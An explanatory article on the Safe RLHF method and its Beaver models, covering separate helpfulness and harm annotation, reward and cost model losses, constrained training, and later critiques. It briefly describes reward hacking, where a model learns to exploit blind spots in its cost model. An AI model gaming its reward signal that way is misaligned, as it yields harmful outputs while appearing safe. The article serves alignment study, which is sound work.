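# Safe RLHF: separate reward and cost models, and the Beaver results

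## The claim, and how the human judgements were collected

Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a method for fine-tuning a language model to be helpful without producing harmful material. Human annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Developers then train a separate network to score each quality, and adjust the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harmfulness under a set limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University released the method as a preprint in October 2023, and the conference version, *Safe RLHF* (2024), was a spotlight paper at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The group applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, in three successive rounds to produce Beaver-v1, v2 and v3, and released its code and data.

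The central claim is that Safe RLHF improves both helpfulness and harmlessness, where other methods tend to improve one while worsening the other. This claim depends on two ideas that need different evidence. The first is that people give less noisy judgements when they answer separate questions about helpfulness and harm instead of one combined question. The second is that training works better with a limit on harm than with harm added to the score at a fixed weight.

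### Ordinary RLHF and its single preference

Ordinary RLHF has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained model on example prompts with good responses, so that it behaves more like an assistant. In preference modelling, the model writes several responses to each prompt, people compare them in pairs and pick the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those picks. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This algorithm is usually PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which uses clipping to keep each update small.

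The link between people's picks and the reward model's scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(y_w,x)}}{e^{R(y_w,x)}+e^{R(y_l,x)}} = \sigma\big(R(y_w,x)-R(y_l,x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning response, $y_l$ the losing one, $R$ the score, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If two responses have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will split evenly. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged.

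A single score has to combine everything people care about, even when those things conflict. Dai and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "Can you help me figure out how to be a serial killer?" Response A refuses and mentions that the activity is illegal. Response B begins to explain the planning and the state of mind required. B does more of what the user asked and has a better structure, while A is safer. An annotator who has to say which is better overall must first decide how much completeness to give up for safety, but the data record only the final choice. If half the annotators chose A and half chose B, the best-fitting reward model would give the refusal and the advice on murder equal scores.

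Most people would presumably pick A here, so this example is simpler than the real problem. Combining helpfulness and harmlessness in one judgement probably does more damage in closer cases, such as a thorough response with one dubious suggestion against a thin but cautious one. The example still shows that separate questions let annotators record B as more helpful and A as less harmful.

### One safety label, then two rankings

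The two-step labelling scheme comes from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset released a few months earlier by a Peking University team with some of the same members.

First, an annotator reads a single response together with its prompt and gives it a safety label, without comparing it to anything else. The annotator checks 14 categories of harm:

- hate speech and offensive language
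- discrimination, stereotypes and injustice
- violence, including aiding or inciting it
- financial crime, property crime and theft
- privacy violation
- drug abuse, weapons and banned substances
- non-violent unethical behaviour
- sexually explicit content
- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, law or safety
- terrorism and organised crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

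Annotators label a question-response pair "safe" only if the response poses no risk in any harm category. A harmful question does not by itself make the pair unsafe, because a good response can remove the risk. The two responses to a prompt can both be safe or both be unsafe.

Second, the annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and ranks them separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness.

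Dai and colleagues learned from early talks with the annotation team that crowdworkers could struggle with the artificial split between helpfulness and harmlessness, so they wrote two guides, one on the harm categories and one on telling the rankings apart. They modelled these on the BeaverTails guides, which required annotators to set law and morality aside when ranking helpfulness, since "what is important is to get the job done". A more detailed plan for a crime therefore counts as a more helpful response. Surprisingly, annotators also had to ignore correctness in this ranking.

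For harmlessness, the same guide counts a bare refusal as safe but ranks a response with more advice, facts and legal grounds as safer. This somewhat blurs the separation between harmlessness and helpfulness, because the more informative of two safe responses tends to rank higher on harmlessness, and being informative is much of what people normally mean by being helpful.

The rankings then go into two datasets that cover the same responses. Each entry in the helpfulness data, $D_R$, contains the prompt $x$, the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. Each entry in the harmlessness data, $D_C$, contains these fields plus the safety labels $s_w$ and $s_l$, which are $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a harmless one.

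The notation is easy to misread because the "winner" $y_w$ in $D_C$ is the *more harmful* response. In the serial-killer example from the paper's conference slides, *Safe RLHF* (2024), response B is $y_w$ in both datasets, in the first because it is more helpful and in the second because it is more harmful. The paper's prose describes the same harmlessness judgement the other way round, as a preference for A over B. The convention exists because the cost model, the network that learns from $D_C$, should give harmful responses high scores. If the more harmful response "wins", the Bradley–Terry formula carries over unchanged, and the safety labels then determine where zero lies.

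### The annotators and the checks on their work

Dai and colleagues hired annotators through a local firm instead of a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, because they wanted face-to-face meetings and closer oversight. They kept 70 of about 200 candidates. The 70 had to have good English and match the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test. Dai and colleagues paid them $7.02 to $9.09 an hour and put this at 1.98 to 2.56 times the local average, but those are the ratios to the Beijing *minimum* wage of $3.55 that Ji and colleagues give for what looks like the same workforce.

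Every finished batch went to the firm's quality team and then to the researchers, who sampled at least 10% of it and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels. At least two researchers had to approve a rejection. The researchers did not require full agreement, partly because of the expense and partly because it would have added more of their own biases to the data.

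During the first two weeks of the BeaverTails project, the researchers rejected every batch of annotations. Annotators were judging safety and ranking the responses in a single pass, and they disagreed with the researchers about what makes a response to a harmful prompt harmless. The disputed questions included whether a factual mistake counts as harm and how an assistant should talk about gun control or legalising marijuana. The researchers then made the safety label a separate step and broke it into the 14 categories. Ji and colleagues credit this change with a rise of about 15% in agreement. Over two months, the annotators' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

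The annotators already had to rank on both helpfulness and harmlessness in the version that failed. Turning "is this harmful?" into a series of small yes-or-no questions helped, so this history supports that change rather than the broader idea of separating the two qualities.

### Does separating the questions improve agreement?

Dai and colleagues tested the separation more directly. They took the responses from the first round of Safe RLHF and had annotators give one overall preference per pair, with the same procedure otherwise. Annotators agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, against 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Two people choosing at random would agree about half the time, so agreement was roughly 12 points above chance for the overall preference and 17 to 19 points above it for the separate judgements. Separating the judgements gave a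 modest gain in agreement, but both kinds of judgement were still noisy.

The researchers' approval moved in the same direction. When they inspected 10% of the single-preference labels, they agreed with fewer than 80% of them, down from at least 90% under the separate scheme. (A model that the group trained on the single-preference labels also gained much less in harmlessness than one trained with Safe RLHF.)

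There are several reasons to discount these numbers somewhat:

- The 90% figure is also the acceptance threshold. Batches that fell short of it went back, so accepted data from the separate scheme had to score at least that well.
- The workforce had probably had months of practice and correction on the separate scheme. The paper describes no similar training period for the single preference.
- Some of the agreement on harmlessness may come from the rules. In BeaverTails, annotators see the safety labels before they rank, and a safe response must always rank above a harmful one. If the same rule applied here, any two annotators would agree automatically whenever one response had a safe label and the other a harmful one. This can't explain the gain on helpfulness, which is the larger of the two.
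- BeaverTails itself has lower figures for separate rankings. Ji and colleagues report agreement of 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, about the same as the 61.65% for a single preference in the later test. The two datasets differ, so this is not a clean comparison, but it suggests that the size of the gain depends a lot on the data.

The BeaverTails annotators agreed far more often on the safety label, 81.68% of the time. A yes-or-no judgement of one response seems much easier than a comparison of two.

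High agreement also doesn't show that the labels are correct, because the researchers chose annotators whose answers matched their own, trained them with their guides, and kept the batches that matched their views. It shows that the annotators learned the researchers' standard, which includes some debatable choices. Under the BeaverTails guide, for example, a strong opinion on a political question counts as unsafe, and a false account of a historical event counts as safe if it has no legal or moral implications and poses no danger. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, which could narrow the range of preferences in the data.

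### The larger PKU-SafeRLHF dataset

Another dataset from the group changed much of this procedure. Ji, Hong and colleagues released it as a preprint in June 2024 and published the final paper, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2025), at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. It contains 44,600 prompts, 265,000 responses with safety labels, and 166,800 items of preference data. Language models wrote most of the prompts, and the responses come from models built on three generations of Meta's Llama.

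The number of harm categories rose from 14 to 19. Cybercrime, copyright, mental manipulation and threats to national security each got their own category, while "controversial topics and politics" was removed. Annotators also graded each harmful response as minor, moderate or severe, depending roughly on whether an individual, a government agency or a nation would have to deal with the consequences. The helpfulness guide now puts accuracy first, whereas BeaverTails annotators were told to ignore it.

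The workforce shrank to 28 annotators, who saw GPT-4's suggested label and reasoning beside each response. The inspection threshold also dropped. GPT-4 checked 20% of each batch and passed it at 80%, after which human inspectors and researchers checked smaller samples and required about 85%. Crowdworkers agreed with the researchers 83.8% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4 did (86.2%). They agreed with GPT-4 82.3% of the time, but this is weak evidence of their accuracy because they could see its answers.

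Some of the labels are plainly wrong. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a prompt from a user who wants to hide a licence plate in order to take petrol without paying. The response labelled "safe" helps with the scheme, and the one labelled "unsafe" doesn't. The paper also reports that GPT-4o-mini screened 43,452 pairs from the dataset and judged the preferred response unsafe in 82.2% of them. Not all of these are labelling errors, because annotators were marking the *safer* of two responses, and both could be harmful. The dataset's own labels also mark only 46% of all responses as unsafe, so probably either GPT-4o-mini was stricter or the pairs were an unusually bad subset. Still, the result shows why a harmlessness ranking needs a separate safety label.

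For the same responses, PKU-SafeRLHF also includes both separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness and a single preference that trades the two off. Ji and colleagues trained three Alpaca models on each kind of preference, and on BeaverTails. The table shows how often each trained model beat the model it started from, first on helpfulness and then on harmlessness.

| Starting model | BeaverTails, separate rankings | PKU-SafeRLHF, single preference | PKU-SafeRLHF, separate rankings |
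|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 76.8% / 83.7% | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 78.7% / 63.8% | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 74.9% / 77.1% | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

Within PKU-SafeRLHF, separate rankings do better than single preferences in all six comparisons, by 3 to 6 points in five and by a negligible 0.4 in the other. But the group used ordinary RLHF on the single preferences and Safe RLHF on the separate rankings, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from asking people two questions. The first two columns show that a single preference on the newer data beat separate rankings on BeaverTails in all six comparisons, mostly by larger margins, even though the BeaverTails models were trained with Safe RLHF. Better prompts, responses and labels seem to have mattered more here than whether annotators gave one judgement or two.

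## Fitting the reward model and the cost model

The reward model and the cost model both start from LLaMA-7B, the pretrained model that Alpaca-7B was fine-tuned from, so each is as large as the language model it scores. Dai and colleagues replaced LLaMA-7B's last layer, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with a randomly initialized layer with a single output. They then trained each model for two passes through the data.

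The network produces a number at every token, but only the last is used as the score, because by then the network has processed the prompt and the whole response. PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Reward Model*, the developers' page for the round-3 reward model, gives an example in which a user types "hello" and the assistant replies "Hello! How can I help you today?" The 28 numbers start at −14.00 and end at 10.75, so the reply's reward is 10.75.

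### The reward loss

Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(y_w,x)-R(y_l,x)\big)\big] + \mu_R\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)^2\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the helpfulness data. The first term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the annotator's actual choice. The loss for a pair is about 0.05 if the winner scores 3 points higher than the loser, and about 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower.

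The second term penalises large scores, whether positive or negative. Dai and colleagues added it to stabilise training and help the network generalise. They set its weight $\mu_R$ to 0 in the first round and 0.01 in the other two.

### The cost loss and the borderline response

Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, which fixes only the differences between those responses' scores, so no particular score means "safe". You could add 5 to every score for one prompt and subtract 5 from every score for another without changing any predicted comparison. A refusal on one topic could then have a higher cost score than dangerous advice on another.

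Adding a constant to the scores of every response to a prompt does little damage to the reward model, because it doesn't change which response is best. But a limit on harm needs a boundary that means the same thing for every prompt. The comparisons also contain little information about where that boundary lies. In the first round, both responses were safe in 12,811 pairs and both were harmful in 13,687. Only 4,837 pairs, about 15%, had one safe and one harmful response.

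The cost model therefore learns from the safety labels as well:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_C = &-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(y_w,x)-C(y_l,x)\big)\big]\\ &-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w,x)\big)+\log \sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l,x)\big)\big]+\mu_C\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)^2\big]\end{aligned}$$

As before, $y_w$ is the more harmful response, and a label $s$ is $+1$ for harmful and $-1$ for harmless. The first line is the same comparison loss as for the reward model. The last term is the same penalty on large scores, and its weight in each round matches the one used for the reward model.

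The two label terms look like an addition from outside the Bradley–Terry formula, but Dai and colleagues derive them from it. Imagine a response $y_0$ that sits exactly on the border between safe and harmful, and set its cost to zero. A harmful response $y$ should "win" a harmfulness comparison against $y_0$, and the formula gives this a probability of

$$p(y \succ y_0 \mid x)=\sigma\big(C(y,x)-0\big)=\sigma\big(C(y,x)\big)$$

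A harmless response should lose to $y_0$, and the probability that it does is $\sigma(0-C(y,x))=\sigma(-C(y,x))$. Because $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a harmless one, $\sigma(s\,C(y,x))$ covers both cases. Each safety label thus works as one more comparison, against a borderline response whose cost is always zero and which never has to be written.

Suppose the cost model gives a harmful response a score of +2 and a harmless one −1. The table shows the loss for this pair, without the penalty on large scores, and how it changes if both scores rise by 2.

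| Part of the loss | Scores +2 and −1 | Scores +4 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Label on the harmful response | 0.127 | 0.018 |
| Label on the harmless response | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| Total | 0.49 | 1.38 |

The gap is 3 in both columns, so the comparison term doesn't change. The total nearly triples because the harmless response now scores above zero when it should score below, and training would push its score back down.

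### How accurate the scores are

Dai and colleagues fitted a new reward model and cost model in each round. They also fitted a "unified" pair on data from all three rounds, for quick evaluation of the finished models. Ranking accuracy is the share of test pairs that a reward or cost model orders as the annotators did, and classification accuracy is the share of responses that the cost model scores on the correct side of zero.

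| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model, ranking | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model, safety classification | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

The group normally considered ranking accuracy above 75% acceptable, and several of the results fall slightly short of that. But annotators agreed with each other less than 70% of the time on either helpfulness or harmlessness. The models matched the recorded choice more often than a second person would have, and much of the remaining error is probably noise in the labels.

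The classification accuracies are harder to interpret because the share of harmful responses changed between rounds. In round 1, about half of the responses in the labelled pairs were harmful, so 95.62% is far better than guessing. By round 3, the language model had become much safer, and about 89% of the responses were harmless. If the test set had the same mix, a rule that called every response safe would have beaten the cost model's 85.88%. Separate error rates for safe and harmful responses would show how well the later cost models worked, but the paper gives only the combined figure.

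The zero point also seems to have moved, although the evidence is a single, plainly harmless exchange. PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, the page for the round-3 network, lists a cost of +0.40 for the same "hello" exchange, just on the harmful side of zero. PKU-Alignment's examples for the round-1 and unified networks list costs of −10.75 and −7.66, respectively.

To see what the safety labels contribute, Dai and colleagues trained a network on the first round's harmlessness comparisons alone. It ranked 69.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.47% when the labels were included, and put 55.4% of responses on the correct side of zero, compared with 95.62%. The second comparison is a bit unfair, because zero has no meaning for a network trained without safety labels, but the scores of safe and harmful responses overlapped so much that no other cut-off would have worked well either. You'd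 expect this overlap if the scores for each prompt include an arbitrary constant that differs between prompts. The 5-point gain in ranking is more surprising, and suggests that the labels also help the network learn which of two responses is more harmful.

*RewardBench* (2024) provides some outside evidence on how well the two round-1 networks rank responses. It measures how often a network scores the better of two responses higher, so chance is 50%. The cost model was right on 81.8% of the safety pairs and 61.7% of the ordinary chat pairs. The reward model was right on 81.8% of the chat pairs but only 29.4% of the safety pairs. It usually preferred the wrong response on safety, which makes sense for a network trained on judgements that set law and morality aside. The benchmark does not test whether the cost model's zero is in the right place.

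### What the errors mean for training

A reward or cost model's error rate on a fixed test set understates how much its errors matter in reinforcement learning, because the language model's responses change in reaction to the scores. PPO favours responses that score well, even when the score is wrong. If the cost model misses harmful advice in a certain style, training can push the language model towards that style, which is called reward hacking. If the cost model instead flags harmless answers, the language model learns to avoid them.

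Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the reward and cost models predict correctly only within a certain range, and that long training against the same scores easily leads to reward hacking. So they compared checkpoints of the language model from the same run and picked one from before the scores became unreliable.

### The objections from Certifiable Safe RLHF

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues give the most detailed criticism of the cost model in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (October 2025). They argue that comparisons can push the predicted cost of responses labelled "safe" above zero, and that the cost model reacts to alarming words more than to meaning.

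Their argument about comparisons uses a toy example. One response is very safe, with a cost fixed at −0.9. Another is also safe, but annotators consistently rank it as slightly more harmful. The comparisons push its cost up, and the safety labels push it down. With $K$ responses there are $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons but only $K$ labels, so the comparisons outweigh the labels as $K$ grows. With five responses, the best-fitting cost for the slightly worse response is about +0.1, which counts as harmful.

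The published loss is different because it adds two label terms for every comparison, so the number of label terms grows as fast as the number of comparisons. If the slightly worse response in the same example gets one label term per comparison, its best-fitting cost is −0.45. More generally, the best-fitting cost of a safe response is never above zero if the scores can move freely and annotators never rank a safe response as more harmful than a harmful one. For the safe response with the highest cost, only comparisons with other safe responses push the cost up. If that cost were above zero, each push would be weaker than the downward pull of the label term that comes with it. A real network can still give a safe response a positive cost, because all its scores depend on the same parameters, but the toy example doesn't explain those mistakes.

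In another calculation by Pandit and colleagues, the Safe RLHF loss imposes a penalty of 12.2 on a pair that the cost model has ordered correctly. But they treat $y_w$ as the safe response, which reverses the original convention. Under the original convention, the same two scores give a loss of about 0.44.

The experiments are more worrying for Safe RLHF. Pandit and colleagues built a rival cost model, a plain classifier of harmful and harmless responses, and compared the two:

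- On responses from a Safe RLHF model to 1,000 prompts, the Safe RLHF cost model passed only 94 as safe, and human reviewers agreed with 86 of those. The classifier passed 786, and reviewers agreed with 714. The two were about equally reliable when they called something safe, but the Safe RLHF cost model rejected hundreds of responses that people considered fine.
- XSTest is a set of 250 harmless prompts with alarming words ("killing time at the airport") and 200 harmful ones. On a combined score from 0 to 1, the Safe RLHF cost model got 0.07 on one set of responses and 0.32 on another. The classifier got 0.91 and 0.96, and human judgements got 0.89 and 0.92.
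- On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, with the classifier trained on the matching training data, the Safe RLHF cost model caught all 534 harmful responses but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. The classifier made 30 mistakes in total.

The last result is equivalent to 57.8% accuracy for the Safe RLHF cost model, compared with 84.5% to 95.6% in the original paper. A difference this large suggests that the two groups used different versions of the model or different cut-offs. Pandit and colleagues show the model's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, but the raw scores run far outside that range, so they must have been converted.

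The errors also look more like the result of a misplaced zero than a reaction to keywords. The cost model flagged 91% of the safe responses and missed no harmful ones, as would happen if every score were somewhat too high. If the tests used the round-3 network, the greeting with a cost of +0.40 would fit this explanation, since it contains no alarming words. Some keyword sensitivity is still plausible, because a refusal to suggest a good place for a murder scored 0.985, much higher than the 0.586 for a list of ways to pass time at the airport. A cleaner test would compare responses that mean the same thing with and without the alarming words.

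### A classifier and a fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues change both the cost model and the way training uses it. Their cost model is a classifier that outputs a probability of harm. They started from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a later Meta model that already had safety training, and fine-tuned its top six layers on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe, including many harmless ones with alarming words. They did not use comparisons between responses.

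During training, the language model maximises

$$J_R-\lambda\,\max(J_C,0)$$

where $J_R$ is average reward, $J_C$ is the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit, and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight, which they set to 20. The penalty disappears once the average is under the limit. Safe RLHF instead adjusts the weight on cost as training goes on.

The "certifiable" part is a theorem that, with a large enough fixed weight, the best possible solution exceeds the limit by no more than a chosen small amount. The theorem concerns the classifier's average score, so it doesn't protect against harm that the classifier misses. In one test with a weight of 30, every response scored as safe, but many became much less helpful.

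To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained language models with each combination and asked people to judge the responses. The table gives the share judged safe, then the share judged both safe and helpful. JailbreakBench is an external set of 200 prompts designed to get around safety training.

| Cost model | Weight on cost | Their own prompts | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted during training | 64.0% / 59.2% | 57.0% / 47.0% |
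| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% / 63.0% | 67.5% / 62.5% |
| Classifier | Adjusted during training | 75.3% / 65.6% | 71.0% / 64.5% |
| Classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% / 90.3% | 91.5% / 85.5% |

Each change helped by itself, the classifier somewhat more than the penalty, and using both helped more than the sum of their separate gains. The results on the paper's own prompts deserve less weight, because the classifier's training examples came from the same collection. But the pattern was nearly the same on the external prompts, and an independent safety classifier ranked the four combinations in the same order.

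This seems to contradict Dai and colleagues, who found that a run with a safety classifier as the cost signal improved harmlessness much less than one with the combined cost model. They argue that training needs both comparisons, to show which response is less harmful even when both are harmful, and labels, to mark where harm begins.

The two findings are compatible, because Pandit and colleagues changed several things at once when they replaced the cost model. Their classifier started from a newer model that already had safety training, and it was trained on different examples with a different loss. Even their test with matching training data kept the newer starting model. Their results are good evidence that a better classifier can beat the Safe RLHF cost model, but only weak evidence that the cost model did worse because it learned from comparisons.

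## Training the language model under a cost limit

In the reinforcement learning stage, PPO adjusts the language model's parameters $\theta$ using scores from both the reward model and the cost model. Dai and colleagues first state the goal in its strictest form:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(y,x)\le 0\ \text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y$$

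No language model can meet this condition exactly, because it gives at least a tiny probability to every possible string of tokens, including harmful ones. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, also call the problem hard to solve with neural networks, since the condition covers every response the model could give. They adopt the same way out as Dai and colleagues and several later groups, which is to limit the *average* cost instead:

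$$\max_\theta\ J_R\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C\le 0,\qquad J_R=\mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big],\quad J_C=\mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)\big]+d$$

The experimenter chooses $d$, and average cost then has to stay at or below $-d$. Setting $d=3$, for example, gives a limit of −3.

### How the weight on cost changes

The limit enters training through the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a weight on cost that changes as training goes on:

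$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \big[-J_R+\lambda J_C\big]$$

If a language model's average cost is over the limit, $J_C$ is positive and the bracket grows without bound as $\lambda$ increases, so that model can't be the solution. If its average cost is under the limit, the bracket is largest at $\lambda=0$, where only the reward counts. The solution is therefore the most helpful model whose average cost is within the limit.

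Training approximates this by alternating small updates to $\theta$ and $\lambda$. For each token, PPO estimates how much better or worse things turned out than expected, separately for reward and cost. Written so that both losses fall as the model improves, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\mathcal{L}_R+\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\mathcal{L}_C$$

The two weights always add up to 1. At $\lambda=1$ reward and cost count equally, and at $\lambda=4$ cost gets 80% of the weight.

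Training also penalises the language model for drifting from a reference model, which is a frozen copy from the start of the round. The size of the drift is $k=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$, which compares how likely the current model and the reference model are to write the response. Dai and colleagues subtract $\beta k$ from the reward and add the same amount to the cost. When the loss combines the two, the result is

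$$\frac{(R-\beta k)-\lambda\,(C+\beta k)}{1+\lambda}=\frac{R-\lambda C}{1+\lambda}-\beta k$$

The drift penalty keeps its full strength whatever $\lambda$ is, because it is included in both the reward and the cost. If it were only in the reward, a high $\lambda$ would shrink it along with the reward, just when training was changing the model most aggressively to reduce cost. However, the penalty gets heavier relative to the reward as $\lambda$ rises.

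The update to $\lambda$ is

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

where $k$ now counts updates, $\alpha$ is a learning rate, and a moving average of recent cost scores, plus $d$, stands in for $J_C$. Using the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ above zero.

The second round's settings were $\lambda=0.5$, $\alpha=0.04$ and $d=3$. If average cost is +1, then $J_C=4$, $\ln\lambda$ rises by $0.04\times0.5\times4=0.08$, and $\lambda$ rises to about 0.542. If average cost is −5, then $J_C=-2$, $\ln\lambda$ falls by 0.04, and $\lambda$ falls to about 0.480. Cost's share of the weight rises from 33.3% to 35.1% in the first case and falls to 32.4% in the second.

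The speed of these changes depends heavily on the current value of $\lambda$. With the same average cost of +1, a single update would take $\lambda$ from 5 to about 11.1, but only from 0.05 to 0.0504. Dai and colleagues' claim that any change in harm shows up rapidly in the multiplier therefore holds only when $\lambda$ is already large. After a long safe stretch has driven $\lambda$ down, it would recover slowly, and the moving average adds some delay.

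### The settings in each round

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost ($-d$) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting $\lambda$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate for $\lambda$ ($\alpha$) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on the original Alpaca examples ($\gamma$) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Passes through the prompts | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The fourth row refers to an extra loss that keeps training the model on its original instruction-following examples so that it doesn't lose general ability. The drift penalty stayed at $\beta=0.1$ throughout, but the reference model changed. It was Alpaca-7B in the first round and the previous round's model after that, so each round could take the model further from Alpaca-7B. A round took 10 to 20 hours on a server with eight GPUs.

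Dai and colleagues criticise earlier methods for needing people to adjust the weight between reward and cost by hand. Safe RLHF sets the weight automatically, but someone still has to choose the cost limit. A limit is probably easier to reason about than a weight, but it is harder than it looks because the limit is in the cost model's units, and the group refitted that model every round. The model's zero point may have moved between rounds, so a limit of −3 in round 2 may not be as strict as −3 in round 3.

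### Three comparisons

Dai and colleagues ran three comparisons to find out which parts of the method matter. They plotted how often each model beat Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and harmlessness, but the text doesn't give the exact win rates or name the judge, so it's hard to say how large the differences were.

The paper tests the changing weight most directly by comparing Safe RLHF with training on $R-\nu C$ with a fixed weight $\nu$, which it calls "reward shaping". Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 were too low and weights of 5, 10 and 100 too high, so the model improved on one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but the models still improved less than with Safe RLHF.

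It isn't obvious that a changing weight should produce a better model than a well-chosen fixed one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the constrained problem with a standard drift penalty reduces to finding a single number, the right $\lambda$. Training with that $\lambda$ as a fixed weight has the same ideal solution. The proof assumes that all scores are bounded and that some model has an average cost strictly below the limit, which both seem reasonable here.

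So the lead over weights of 1 and 2 probably has a more practical explanation:

- The best fixed weight may lie between the values that the group tried.
- A changing weight may take the model through better intermediate versions, and the group stopped training early to avoid reward hacking.
- The formula for reward shaping doesn't divide by $1+\nu$, so a high fixed weight would drown out the drift penalty in a way that a high $\lambda$ doesn't. This could account for some of the damage at 10 and 100.

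On this view, adjusting $\lambda$ is useful mainly because it avoids a search over weights. Chittepu and colleagues also avoid training the language model. They estimate $\lambda$ once on a small set of prompts, then sample several responses from an unmodified language model and pick the one with the highest $R-\lambda C$. The limit still applies only to average cost, and the estimate can be inaccurate if users' prompts differ from the ones used to set $\lambda$.

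Another model, trained with ordinary PPO on single-preference labels, became notably more helpful but was less harmless than the Safe RLHF model. Because this run changed the labels and also removed the cost model and the cost limit, the comparison can't show how much asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately contributed.

The remaining run, which used a safety classifier's output as the cost, is the best test of the cost model itself, although its smaller gain in harmlessness may be due to that particular classifier.

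### Very safe answers can offset unsafe ones

A limit on the average cost allows some responses to be harmful as long as others are safe enough. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In the paper's example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0, but the second answer is harmful.

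A stricter limit on average cost can still allow many harmful responses. Suppose safe responses have a cost of −10 and harmful ones have a cost of +1. A limit of 0 would then allow 91% of responses to be harmful, and a limit of −3 would still allow 64%. Real costs are more spread out than this, but average cost alone is a poor measure of how many responses are harmful.

Peng and colleagues' alternative, RePO, replaces each cost with $\max(C,0)$ before averaging. A very safe response then counts as zero and can't make up for anything. In practice, RePO splits each batch by the sign of the cost. It trains on safe responses for reward alone, and on unsafe ones for reward and cost together. The weight on cost never falls. It grows by an amount proportional to the average of $\max(C,0)$, up to a cap. (The fixed penalty from Pandit and colleagues doesn't prevent compensation, because it depends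 on how far the *average* is over the limit.)

They trained Alpaca-7B with RePO, using the round-1 reward and cost models, and compared it with the released Beaver-v1. They also trained a newer, smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, with both RePO and Safe RLHF. The table shows results on PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, except in the last column, where GPT-4o judged responses to 518 prompts, mostly from other safety datasets.

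| Model | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Beaver-v1 | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B with RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B with Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B with RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

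Beaver-v1's average cost is 12.5 points below the limit of 0 that Dai and colleagues set in round 1, but its own cost model still scores more than 9% of its responses as harmful.

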